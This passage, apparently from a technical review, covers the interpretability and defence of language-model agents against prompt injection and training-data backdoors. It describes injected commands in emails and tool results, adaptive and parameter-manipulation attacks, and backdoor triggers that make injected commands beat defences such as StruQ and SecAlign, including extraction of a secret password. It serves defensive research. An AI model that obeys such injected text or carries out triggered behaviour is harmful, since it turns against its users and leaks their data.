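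Across all 96 runs, the rate at layer 24 was 54.2%. It fell to 32.3% when the group edited every token of the tool output, and to 27.1% when they instead edited at both layers 20 and 22. Between layers 20 and 24, attention to the text around the tool output rose from 0.312 to 0.445. The model may therefore reread the context after the edit, but this measurement does not identify which components do so.

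The edits also transferred poorly between channels, the sources from which untrusted text reaches the agent. A direction learned from synthetic tool outputs lowered the success rate of attacks through those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but it had little effect on attacks in AgentDojo's Slack suite or through stored memory. A direction learned from memory attacks lowered their success rate from 62.4% to 18.5%. Transfer was poor even within AgentDojo, where a direction learned on the Slack suite lowered the attack success rate in the office-work suite only from 31.2% to 30.5%.

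Probes can read the role signal independently of the channel. When the group removed the part of the state from which a linear classifier could identify the channel, the AUC for reading the role fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. Overlap between role and channel information therefore does not seem to explain why the directions transfer poorly between channels. Transfer was poor both for the tool-output and memory directions, which the group estimated from differences in source role, and for the AgentDojo suite directions, which it estimated from hijacked and resisted runs. A role signal that probes can read in every channel may therefore still need a different edit in each. On Llama, the fixed direction did not help against attackers who adapted to the edit. Their success rate was 26.3% without it and 27.4% with it.

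### Direct attacks on a system prompt

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a similar late effect with an explicit system prompt that restricted a customer-service assistant to one company's products. The 300 test queries included open attacks, disguised attacks and harmless questions. For each successful attack, they replaced the state at the last prompt token with the average state from attacks that the model had resisted.

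Across models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, these patches had little effect in the first 37% to 44% of the layers. They worked best at a layer 63% to 91% of the way through the network, depending on the model, where they stopped 77% to 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A probe could distinguish attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer of Qwen3-4B. In the first layer, this distinction depended largely on spelling, since a detector there caught only 13.3% of attacks in which digits replaced letters.

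Wen and colleagues also ran a control that helps address Mogford's problem, that random disturbances stopped attacks as often as a targeted patch did. They used prompts on which Qwen3-4B sometimes complied and sometimes resisted. Patching in the resistant average at layer 24 raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%. A random vector of the same size lowered it to 15%, so general disruption cannot explain the increase.

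The experiment shows that the signal can be intercepted at layer 24, but the model probably doesn't make the decision there, despite the paper's title. Replacing the whole state at that layer flipped 90.5% of cases, but replacing only what attention added there flipped 21.4%, as did replacing only what the small network added. Most of the relevant information had already arrived from earlier layers.

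The evidence is weaker for cases like the email assistant. For injections in retrieved documents on many topics, patching with the average from resisted runs stopped at most 43.3% of successful attacks, and a random vector did equally well. In a separate pilot, patching with a donor state from direct attacks stopped 95.5% of 44 successful indirect attacks. A late intervention can therefore work on indirect injections, but its success depends heavily on the donor state. A single patch also had less effect in reasoning models and did not control agents over several steps.

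### Attention to the injected text

Patching shows when information has reached the pre-action token. Attention is the operation that brings it there, and an older account of prompt injection starts from it. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and can draw on different tokens. According to *Attention Tracker* (2024), an injection distracts certain heads from the original instruction. Its detector measures the attention that each head gives from the last token to the instruction I and to the data D:

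focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D)).

The method keeps only the attention heads whose focus is clearly lower on attacks than on normal inputs, and flags an input as an attack when their average focus falls too low.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this on five models in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. The average AUC was 0.97 on short, single-turn attacks but only 0.57 on AgentDojo. Long tool outputs are part of the problem. If a head spread its attention evenly over 20 tokens of instruction and 20 tokens of data, its focus on the instruction would be 0.5. With 380 tokens of harmless data, its focus would be 0.05 even without an attack.

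The direction of the change also varied. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave relatively more attention to the instruction in AgentDojo runs with an attack, which is the opposite of distraction. When tested on AgentDojo, a classifier that could use both kinds of heads reached an average AUC of 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, but no more than 0.65 after training on other data. The AgentDojo set had only 51 samples, so these values are imprecise. Still, they suggest that a loss of attention to the instruction is not a general sign of injection. Gupta and Tembey had better results with a measure of attention shift in two newer models.

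*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attention to the injected text contributes to an attack's success by blocking that attention in 28 successful attacks on one model. Blocking it in a band of middle-to-late layers changed the outcome in 32% of cases, compared with 14% for earlier layers and 11% for later ones. Attention in that band therefore contributes to some attacks, but most succeeded without it.

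### A small case traced with an attribution graph

Patching tests one place at a time, while an attribution graph is meant to map a whole chain of influences for a single prompt. Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* explains the method, which replaces parts of the model with a substitute trained to compute more interpretable units called features. The nodes of the graph are input tokens, features and possible output tokens, and the edges are estimates of how strongly each node affects another. Researchers then strengthen, weaken or reverse features to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

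In Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B read a tool result that contained an injected request to send an email. It made another tool call but did not send the email. Zenity Labs traced the strongest edges back from the start of this call to the last token of the input, the word "email", and the token that had opened an earlier, legitimate tool call. The model may therefore have been repeating a pattern from the conversation more than following the injected command. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because all 544 prompts in the dataset contained an earlier legitimate tool call and many of the injections failed.

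Changing one feature at the last token made the model ask the user whether to carry out the request. Strengthening the features at "email" lowered the probability of a tool call from 76.2% to 38.1%, and reversing them also lowered it, to 45.7%. If these features simply promoted the call, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

The graph also had gaps because the substitute does not reproduce all of the model's computation, and some of the strongest influences came from the part it misses. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why a head attended to the injected text.

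### Estimates in place of patches

Patching every component separately takes too much computation in a large model. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from the gradient, the rate at which the score F changes with the state:

estimated Δ = ∇F(a) · δ.

This is attribution patching, which assumes that F changes at a constant rate from a to a + δ. Suppose F is the probability of a function call, 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), and a patch moves a from −6 to 6. The true change is about 0.995, but the estimate is 0.03 because the gradient at −6 is so small.

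Zhang and Wang show that the largest part of the error is usually ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. This term depends on how the rest of the network responds, so it can't be determined from the patched component alone. A correction that calculates the term in several small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. An actual patch is still the better test of a claim about one important component.

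### What patching cannot show

The results of actual patches also depend on how success is measured. At layer 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, whole-state patches flipped none of the choices between two tools, but 25.6% of those among six tools. The two-tool patches shifted the logits slightly, but too little to overcome the recipient's margin. Counting only flips would therefore place the start of the effect later in the two-tool task than in the six-tool task.

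Exchanging a single component has a further risk, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge: the edit may open a route through the network that neither original run used. Suppose a state has coordinates (x, y), and the donor's margin depends only on y, as 5y. The recipient is at (0, 0) and the donor at (2, 0), so the runs differ only in x, which the later layers ignore. If researchers estimated d from other prompts in which x and y varied together, d might point halfway between the two axes. The results would then be

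| Patch | New state | Shift in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Along d | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Complement | (1, −1) | −5 |

Patching along d changes the output by giving y a value it had in neither run. Someone who ran only this patch would conclude that the donor and recipient produce different outputs because they differ along d, even though patching the whole state has no effect.

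In the tool-choice data from Yu and colleagues, the whole-state patch always had a larger effect than the role patch, and the complement patch shifted the margin the same way. A dormant route is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for their result. The data don't show how the unedited model uses the role direction when it chooses a tool.

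## Can editing internal states stop injections?

An edit to the email assistant's internal states should stop the outsider's sentence from working as a command while leaving the email usable as information. Both parts of this aim are causal effects, so a tester can measure them. The command effect is B(s), the earlier measure of bypass, computed for the edited model. For the information effect, let Pₑ stand for probabilities in the edited model and u for the clean email. Let u′ be a clean email in which the meeting has moved from ten o'clock to noon, and let b be a summary that gives the time as noon. Then

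information effect = Pₑ(Y = b | do(U = u′), do(S = s)) − Pₑ(Y = b | do(U = u), do(S = s)).

A good edit should bring the command effect close to zero. The information effect should be as large as it was before the edit, and it should stay that large when both emails also contain the injection. For example, if the command effect is 0.60 and the information effect is 0.95 before the edit, they might be 0.02 and 0.94 afterward.

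### Why deleting the text fails

A filter that deletes the whole email reduces both effects to zero. Russinovich tested such filters on AgentDojo with gpt-oss-20b. PIGuard, a classifier that screens tool results, lowered the attack success rate from 46.6% to 1.1%. But it deleted 56% of harmless tool results, and the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell to 58% of its normal level.

Another filter, PromptGuard-2, deleted no harmless results, but when it caught an attack, it removed the whole message, including data the user needed. In attacked sessions, the agent completed 31% of its users' tasks with this filter, compared with 55% without a filter. Removing only the injected sentence would be less destructive, but the filter would have to identify exactly where it begins and ends, and the assistant could no longer tell the user that the sender had asked for the inbox.

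Deletion is also harder once the model has read the text. For every token, each attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much attention later tokens give to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The model keeps these vectors in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each new token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *KVEraser* that a passage's influence spreads into the cached states of all later tokens, so removing the passage's own entries leaves traces elsewhere. Exact removal requires recomputing everything after the passage. Their method instead replaces the passage's entries with learned ones and reuses the rest of the cache. This saves computation, but it still aims to erase the passage, so the meeting time would disappear along with the command.

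### How CounterSteer finds a direction

Russinovich's defence, CounterSteer, subtracts a fixed vector from the state of every token in a tool result while the model reads the prompt, before it generates anything. The edit doesn't depend on a detector, so an attacker cannot escape it by avoiding detection.

To find the vector, the method runs the model on a factorial set of injected instructions that varies four factors. One is how strongly the instruction claims authority: not at all, softly, firmly or by explicitly replacing earlier instructions. The others are its voice, the action it requests, and whether the surrounding context delegates authority to it, as when a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a document. Directions found without the delegation factor did not generalise. A further control indicated that the signal tracked granted authority and not just the mention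 of instructions.

The method averages the model's states over the injected text. From each average it subtracts the mean of all cases with the same source document, delegation status and requested action. The candidate direction is what still separates the two outcomes:

d = mean adjusted state when the model followed − mean adjusted state when it resisted.

Comparing cases within such groups serves the same purpose as back-door adjustment. Each comparison holds the document fixed, so even if the model obeys more often when an email concerns money, that topic can't influence the direction d. But d comes from observed behaviour, so it may reflect the model's choice without affecting it.

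Two checks rank the candidates before any causal test:

- Directions computed from separate parts of the data should point the same way. The reference value is a cosine similarity of 0.70, where 1 means identical directions.
- The direction should separate followed from resisted injections at a level of claimed authority that was absent from the fitting data. The reference value is an AUC of 0.65.

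Most candidates fail at this stage, but the reference values are not strict limits. The direction for GLM-4.5-Air had a similarity of only 0.31 to 0.33 and still passed the later tests.

The causal test requires that subtracting d from the injected text make the model follow fewer injections and that adding d make it follow more, without the model refusing to act more often. Adding d raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% in GLM-4.5-Air. In Gemma-4-31B, every injection already succeeded, so only the decrease could be tested. Random directions of the same size never raised the rate, so general disruption does not explain the increases.

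A "prohibition" direction separated held-out attacks cleanly but failed this test, because steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. The role direction also failed in Qwen3-30B, but the deployed vector in gpt-oss-20b includes a small role component.

### The edit and its results

With σ for the spread of the fitting data along d and α for the strength, the edit is

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖.

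The fraction scales the new state to length one, and the factor ‖h‖ restores the original length. For example, if h = (3, 4), d = (0, 1) and ασ = 4, subtraction gives (3, 0) and rescaling gives (5, 0). The edit removes the component along d but also increases the other component from 3 to 5, so it can disturb information unrelated to commands. The deployed strengths are large, about 8σ in gpt-oss-20b and 12σ in Qwen3-30B.

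The table shows results on a fixed set of 180 AgentDojo cases. The adaptive attacks come from AutoDojo, a program that rewrites each injection up to six times in response to the defended agent's behaviour. Performance on ordinary tasks is relative to the unedited model.

| Model | Attack success, no edit | With edit | Ordinary tasks | Adaptive attack, no edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
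| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 37.7% | 30.7% |

Llama's perfect score on ordinary tasks means little because the unedited model solved only 13 to 15 of 56. Llama's adaptive result is also much weaker than those of the two larger models.

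In a separate comparison on gpt-oss-20b, the edited agent completed 72% of its users' tasks in attacked sessions, compared with 55% without the edit, so it was still using the tool results that contained the injections. Part of the gain presumably comes from the agent no longer abandoning the user's task for the attacker's.

### How well the edit separates commands from information

Russinovich also placed standard test questions inside tool results to see whether gpt-oss-20b could still reason about edited text. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed at 91.2%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell from 81.0% to 70.2%. On the multiple-choice questions, the model did as well as before when the right answer came first in the list, but lost 9 to 12 points when it came later. Its score on following formatting instructions fell by 15 points, but this drop is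 ambiguous because the edit is meant to weaken instructions inside tool results. The multiple-choice results are clearer evidence of lost information.

Much of this performance loss seems to come from the size of the edit. In an earlier AgentDojo run, editing along the fitted direction lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 14.5 percentage points, while edits of the same size along two random directions lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3 points. A better direction might therefore not help much, and a weaker edit would let more attacks through.

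Injections are harder to stop when the user delegates to the document. In 36 of the 180 cases, the user's request told the agent to act on instructions in the retrieved content. These cases included all 14 attacks that still succeeded against the edited gpt-oss-20b and 8 of the 13 that still succeeded against the edited Qwen3-30B. The user has authorised instructions from the document without knowing that an attacker wrote one of them. To stop these attacks, a defence would have to establish who wrote each instruction, which cannot be determined from the document's role.

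Some attacks contain no command. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, users ask the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker adds a false item to it. The harm comes through the information effect, which the edit is meant to preserve.

CounterSteer also only partly resists parameter manipulation, in which the attacker changes a value inside a legitimate action. For example, the employee might ask the assistant to send a report to a colleague, and the injected text supplies a different address. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of the injection in each of 18 test cases. At least one wording succeeded in 13 cases with the edit, compared with all 18 without it. The success rate per attempt fell from 70.8% to 30.3%. Injections worded as mild corrections were among the strongest attacks, perhaps because the direction came from injections that claimed authority more openly.

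In these attacks, a probe on the injected text predicted whether the model would adopt the attacker's value barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.527. When the model wrote the value, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.90. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then acted on the quotation. The influence thus passed through generated tokens, which the edit does not change directly. Steering those tokens as well made no detectable difference, with 4 of 65 attacks succeeding, compared with 5 before.

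### Attackers who know the vector

In the strictest test of attackers who knew of the defence, Russinovich assumed they had the exact vector and could use gradients to optimise text against the edited gpt-oss-20b. They triggered a new tool call in 2 of 52 attempts. Against the unedited model, however, the optimised text succeeded less often than the plain injection (22 times compared with 26), so the attack may not have been very strong. No test used text designed to have a small component along d.

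The direction also blocked attacks in emails from a source it was not fitted to. Of 2,052 attacks that had succeeded against other models in a public competition, 128 succeeded against gpt-oss-20b without the edit and none did with it. The attackers had never faced this defence, so the result is stronger evidence that the edit transfers to new text than that it resists attacks adapted to it.

All of these emails arrived as tool results. If the employee pastes a poisoned email into their own message, the edit does not apply to it. In principle, the software could mark other untrusted text in the same way, but nobody has evaluated this.

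### Pruning the stored context

*CachePrune* (2025) edits the KV cache instead of the residual stream. It looks for individual numbers in the stored keys and values, called "neurons", that trigger the model to carry out tasks found in the context. Pruning them should make the model treat the context only as data. Unlike deletion, pruning leaves the text and most of its stored representation in place.

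The search for neurons to prune starts with a loss related to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Here the preferred response follows the user's request and the rejected one carries out the injected instruction. Feature attribution estimates how much each stored number contributes to this loss. The method prunes about 0.5% of the neurons in the stored context and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

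*CachePrune* reports that on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the attack success rate in Llama-3-8B fell from 27.9% to 7.4%. No public code was available, so Russinovich wrote his own version and first tried it in a similar setting, where the attack success rate fell from 51% to 1%. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.734, compared with 0.783 without an attack. These results support the basic method, although nearly all of the 100 questions came from one article.

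The effect was smaller in agents. On AgentDojo, pruning lowered the attack success rate of gpt-oss-20b from 48.3% to 21.6% and kept 88.7% of its performance on ordinary tasks. CounterSteer lowered the attack success rate to 9.1% and kept 90.6% of ordinary performance. Russinovich had fitted both methods on data other than AgentDojo. Eight attacks that had failed against the unedited model succeeded against the pruned one.

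*CachePrune* did not test agents against attackers who knew of the defence. When Russinovich ran such a test with AutoDojo, attacks against pruning succeeded 30.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 55.8% on Qwen3-30B, both well above the rates for CounterSteer. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded less often against pruning (25.2%) than against CounterSteer (30.7%). Russinovich developed CounterSteer and used his own version of CachePrune in these comparisons.

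Reasoning models also appear to pose a difficulty for *CachePrune*. It calculates its loss at the first token of the response, where a short answer to the user already differs from a response that executes an injected command. In gpt-oss-20b, however, the two responses began with the same reasoning and diverged only after 4 to 36 tokens. The loss at the first token was therefore exactly zero and could not be used to identify which neurons to prune.

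### Detectors that learn the conversation

Instead of editing every tool result, a system can use a probe to decide when to intervene. This should interfere less with ordinary tasks, provided the probe detects the injection itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that the usual evaluation of such probes can't establish whether they do.

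In that evaluation, positive examples come from moments when an agent has just read an injection, and negative examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs. A classifier using only seven statistics about the conversation, such as the number of messages and the length of the latest tool result, reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on. The probes scored only slightly higher.

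Position and length both correlate with injections, but for different reasons. AgentDojo places injections at predictable moments, so a run's position is confounded with the attack rather than an effect of it. Injections do increase length, but so does any added text, so length is a poor sign of a command.

To remove the confounding, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run, meaning a run of the same task without an injection. This is close to comparing do(U = u + i) with do(U = u). But the two runs might already have diverged by that moment, for example if the agent had chosen different tools. To check, they replayed the tool calls of clean runs with the injection inserted. In four models, 85% to 89% of the resulting prompts matched the real attacked prompts token for token, so the injected text is the only difference in those pairs.

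The researchers also built harmless look-alikes by keeping the format of an attack, including its claim to come from the user, and replacing the command with a notice such as a change of meeting time. The next table gives medians across six open models for applications the probes were trained on. "Matched training" means the researchers added clean twins, look-alikes and some plain-text attacks to the training data. They also used a slightly different classifier, which accounts for part of the rise in AUC.

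| Measure | Standard probe | Matched training |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in the usual evaluation | 0.99 | about 1.00 |
| AUC against clean twins | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions to people flagged | 90% | 33% |

The standard probe's AUC of 0.87 means that it picks up part of the injection, but at its default threshold it flags most of these moments even when the injection is absent. If the model's operator sent every flagged result to a slower second check, the standard probe would trigger about 315,000 checks per million tool results, compared with 74,000 after matched training. A stricter threshold hides much of this difference because most clean twins score below it.

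In applications absent from training, the improved probe still flagged only 6% of clean twins, but it caught 58% of attacks written in plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. At a threshold set on the training applications, the two probes stopped similar shares of the attacks that had fooled the agent, 82% and 80%. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who knew about the probe and could write text that made the model's internal states look harmless.

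Comparing an injected input with its clean twin tests whether the injected text raises the probe's score, but not whether editing the same internal direction would change the model's action. When Russinovich steered along the prohibition direction, the model's action did not change.

Even a nearly perfect detector may not stop injections if the response to a detection is weak. Russinovich tested AGRI, a defence that inserts prepared text into the model's reasoning when a probe detects an injection. His version of the probe reached an AUC above 0.99, yet adaptive attacks on Qwen3-30B still succeeded 41.1% of the time, often after the probe had detected them.

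CounterSteer, CachePrune, these probes and the position-ID repair that Wang and colleagues proposed all require access to the model's internals. Providers have that access to their own models, and Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A company that uses a model only through a provider's interface cannot apply these methods itself, but it can still rerun the agent with the email masked and compare the actions.

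## How do backdoor attacks differ from prompt injection?

In the attacks described so far, the outsider could write an email but could not influence the model's training. A backdoor attacker can influence training, and does so to plant a trigger that later switches on a chosen behaviour. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists rare words, whole sentences, grammatical patterns and writing styles among the possible triggers.

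### Two causal structures

Let D be the training data, W the weights that training produces, S the system prompt, U the untrusted text and N the random numbers used for sampling. Leaving out the internal states,

W = train(D)

Y = g(S, U, W, N).

A prompt injection changes only U. It works because ordinary training produced a network in which a command in an email can affect the output. A backdoor attacker changes D first, and training then turns the planted correlation into a causal path from the trigger to the output.

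To compare the two, let T be 1 if the input contains the suspicious text and 0 if it does not. The effect of this text on action a in a model with weights w is

E(w) = P(Y = a | do(T = 1), do(W = w)) − P(Y = a | do(T = 0), do(W = w)).

The effect E(w) of a backdoor trigger w is close to zero in a model trained on clean data and large in a compromised one. An ordinary prompt injection can have a large effect in both.

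| | Prompt injection | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The untrusted text | The training data or weights, and later the input |
| Route to the output | Left open by ordinary training | Created by the tampering |
| Effect of the text in a clean model | Can be large | Close to zero |
| What a tester needs to measure it | A sample injection | The trigger |

Zhou and colleagues also count as backdoors some attacks that leave the weights unchanged and work only through the model's input. By the comparison above, these are closer to prompt injections. An accidental shortcut differs from a backdoor because its cue usually appears in normal inputs, where testing can reveal it.

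### Why tests on clean inputs miss a backdoor

Suppose a compromised email assistant forwards the inbox 98% of the time when it sees the trigger and never otherwise. If one ordinary email in ten million contains the trigger by chance, the assistant will forward the inbox at about that rate on ordinary emails. A tester who tries 3,000 ordinary emails and sees no leak can correctly say with 95% confidence that the rate on such emails is below 0.1%. But when an attacker inserts the trigger, the probability of a leak, P(forward | do(T = 1)), is still 0.98.

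The logs contain no cases with the trigger present (T = 1), and no adjustment formula can make up for their absence. This violates positivity, the requirement that every value of the cause occur with some probability among the cases being compared. The problem is not confounding, because a tester can set the whole prompt, and a few runs with the trigger would expose the backdoor.

An experiment could fill the gap, but the tester would need to know which trigger to insert. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. *BEEAR* (2024) lists this huge search space as one reason defences developed for image models do not transfer directly to language models.

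### A trigger that gives injected commands authority

An attacker can also combine the two methods. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned the instruction-tuning data of three open models. They assumed the attacker could contribute a small share of the examples but could not control the training procedure or how others ran the model. The trigger made the model carry out whichever injected command came with it, so the attacker could choose the command after training.

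Chen and colleagues then acted as the developer and trained the compromised models with StruQ or SecAlign, the two defences in which Li and colleagues had found a position shortcut. Chen and colleagues did not test Wallace and colleagues' method because its training data is not public.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate of an injected command without the trigger, then with it. In the first test, the command asks for a particular web address in the reply, in the second for an answer to an unrelated question, and in the third for a password that the system prompt tells the model to keep secret.

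| Test and defence | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address, StruQ | 14.4% → 100% | 0% → 96.4% | 0.8% → 100% |
| Web address, SecAlign | 0.4% → 97.8% | 0.4% → 97.8% | 0% → 98.2% |
| Unrelated question, StruQ | 0% → 92.5% | 2.5% → 94.4% | 0.6% → 98.1% |
| Unrelated question, SecAlign | 0% → 99.4% | 0.6% → 98.1% | 0% → 90.0% |
| Password, StruQ | 7.7% → 73.6% | 12.5% → 88.9% | 26.9% → 81.7% |
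| Password, SecAlign | 6.7% → 60.6% | 54.8% → 63.5% | 6.7% → 59.1% |

The group also tried four established attacks that reword or surround the command without using the trigger. Against SecAlign, none succeeded more than 0.2% of the time in the web-address test, which suggests that adding text to the prompt does not alone explain the trigger's effect.

Of the three tests, only the password test uses a command that contradicts an explicit rule in the system prompt. The trigger was somewhat less effective in this test. In one case it added only about nine percentage points, because Mistral, after SecAlign training, already revealed the password in 54.8% of plain attacks.

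In models without a defence, the trigger also almost always stopped the model from answering the user's own question. The models still answered it at least 94% of the time with a plain injection, often alongside the attacker's, but at most 0.6% of the time with the trigger. The compromised models scored at most 0.5% lower than clean ones on MMLU, a general-knowledge test whose questions do not contain the trigger, so a buyer who checked only such scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

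### Why hierarchy training leaves the route open

StruQ lowers the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log P(y | x; θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and the sum runs over examples in which x contains an injected command and y answers the original instruction. None of these inputs contains the attacker's trigger. Two networks that respond identically to all of them have the same loss, even if one obeys triggered commands and the other ignores them. The training reduces the effect of a command when T = 0, but it puts no direct pressure on the effect when T = 1. SecAlign has a different loss, which also penalises the response to the injected command, but it too contains only inputs without the trigger.

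The training can still weaken a backdoor as a side effect, because the same weights process triggered and ordinary text. The size of this effect seems to depend on how firmly the model has learned the trigger. Chen and colleagues tampered with 2% of the training examples in most of their experiments. Lowering this to 0.5% made little difference in the web-address test on Qwen2-7B. At 0.1%, StruQ training reduced the attack's success rate from about 70% to about 7%.

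Training on clean examples has the same weakness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B that made it answer rudely, then fine-tuned it on 128 clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 80% for three of the four kinds of trigger, but fell from 83.5% to 1.8% for the fourth, a style of paraphrase. *BEEAR* cites earlier findings that safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback also failed to remove backdoors, and that adversarial training sometimes strengthened them.

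### Which components carry the behaviour

If training without the trigger can't reliably remove a backdoor, engineers might look for it inside the network. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, to produce toxic text after a trigger phrase. They then used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. If the component carries the trigger's effect, ablating it should make the toxic text rarer.

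A classifier gave the intact model's text after the trigger an average toxicity probability of 0.29. Ablating the MLP, the small network that follows attention, in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating attention in any of layers 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.29, and ablating components after layer 8 had little effect. Ablating the first MLP brought the score to zero, but the model no longer wrote coherent language, so that result is weak evidence about the backdoor.

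Lamparth and Reuel also tried to restore the behaviour. With the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 both ablated, the score was 0.12. Replacing each MLP with a much simpler substitute, built from two main directions in its outputs, raised the score to 0.19, but rescaling those directions lowered it to 0.07. As in the steering experiments on injections, the partial recovery is better evidence than the original drop. Activation patching in a tiny version of the model was inconclusive because the inserted states disrupted the output too much. Mogford later had the same problem with role directions.

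This backdoor was weak even before the ablations, and Lamparth and Reuel caution that the results may not extend to stronger attacks or larger models. Later studies point to different parts of the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, ablating about 3% of a model's attention heads reduced the attack success rate by over 90%. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors* places the link between trigger and behaviour mainly in the MLPs of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The backdoor survived ablation of fewer than 12 MLP blocks alone, but ablating four to six along with the attention updates was enough to disable it.

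The two findings are compatible if many MLPs store the association redundantly and a few attention heads carry or amplify the signal that activates it. The findings may also come from different backdoors that work through different parts of the model. In either case, a lower attack success rate does not by itself show that an edit has removed the backdoor. The edited model should respond to a triggered input much as it does to the same input without the trigger, and if it produces gibberish for both, the edit has only damaged it.

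### Rewriting the input as a front door

A defender who does not know the trigger can also try to remove it from the input. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models*, do this by rewriting the input, and they justify the method with front-door adjustment. A separate, fine-tuned language model produces text M with the same meaning as the input X. With C for the attack as a hidden common cause and Y for the output of the model under protection, the graph is

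X → M → Y

X ← C → Y.

The front-door formula then combines the protected model's responses to the possible rewrites. Liu and colleagues tested the method against word-, sentence- and grammar-level triggers. It lowered the attack success rate from 93.63% to 15.12%, while the best competing defence lowered it only to 66.61%.

These are good results, but front-door adjustment does not fully explain them. The trigger is a cause of the output, so a correct estimate of P(Y | do(X = x)) for a triggered input x would reproduce the 93.63% rate. A defence that lowers the rate to 15.12% has changed the model's input.

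The formula itself leads to the same conclusion. If the protected model sees only the rewrite m, the original text x′ has no further effect on Y, so P(Y | m, x′) = P(Y | m). The front-door formula then reduces to

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(M = m | X = x) P(Y | M = m), where the sum runs over all rewrites m.

This is the behaviour of a rewriter followed by the protected model. The attack's success rate depends on how often the rewriter keeps the trigger. If the attack works as well as before when the trigger is kept and never works otherwise, a fall from 93.63% to 15.12% means that about 16% of rewrites keep the trigger.

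Liu and colleagues report that removing parts of the method showed the front-door criterion and formula to be important, possibly because combining several rewrites prevents a single bad one from determining the answer.

### Does the rewrite meet the front-door conditions?

The mediator M must carry the whole effect of X on Y. It does if the protected model receives only the rewrite, but not if the software also passes on the original text, because the trigger can then affect the output directly. There must also be no open back-door path between X and M, and there is none if the rewriter is fixed and reads only X.

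The remaining condition is that X block every back-door path between M and Y. Suppose the rewriter and the protected model come from the same family and learned from the same tampered data D. When comparing systems trained on different data, an analyst would find the path

M ← rewriter's weights ← D → protected model's weights → Y,

which X does not block. In any one system, both sets of weights are constant, so this path creates no correlation and the condition holds. But meeting the conditions doesn't protect the system. A rewriter that copied the trigger into every rewrite would meet all three of them, and the formula would correctly predict that the attack succeeds.

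Using a rewriter from the same model family is risky because it might have the same backdoor. It could then respond to the trigger as the attacker intended instead of paraphrasing the text. A rewriter can also introduce a trigger. One trigger Kim and Lee tested is the style in which GPT-4o rewrites instructions, so paraphrasing with GPT-4o as a defence could activate that backdoor on clean inputs. If the trigger is part of the text's meaning, such as its topic, a faithful rewrite will keep it.

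For the email assistant, rewriting could remove the trigger from an injection, leaving a plain injection that hierarchy training has a better chance of stopping. But a rewrite that preserves the meaning also keeps the outsider's command, and the rewriter is itself a language model that might obey it.

*Enhancing Front-door Defense with Causal Effect Maximization in Large Language Models* (2026) refines the choice of rewrites by selecting for the largest individual treatment effect, which is the difference a change makes to the outcome in a single case. Compared with existing causal defences, the method lowered the attack success rate by 6.4% on average, with similar accuracy on clean inputs and less computation. It needs no access to the protected model's internals, so a company could use it through a provider's interface. The selection may produce better rewrites, but they could still contain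 the trigger.

Defenders can also rewrite suspicious data before a model learns from it, which acts on D instead of U. If rewriting removes the trigger from the training examples, the model does not learn the correlation. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) finds that a rewriter given harmless samples for reference works better than plain paraphrasing. The method did not significantly reduce performance on seven standard language benchmarks.

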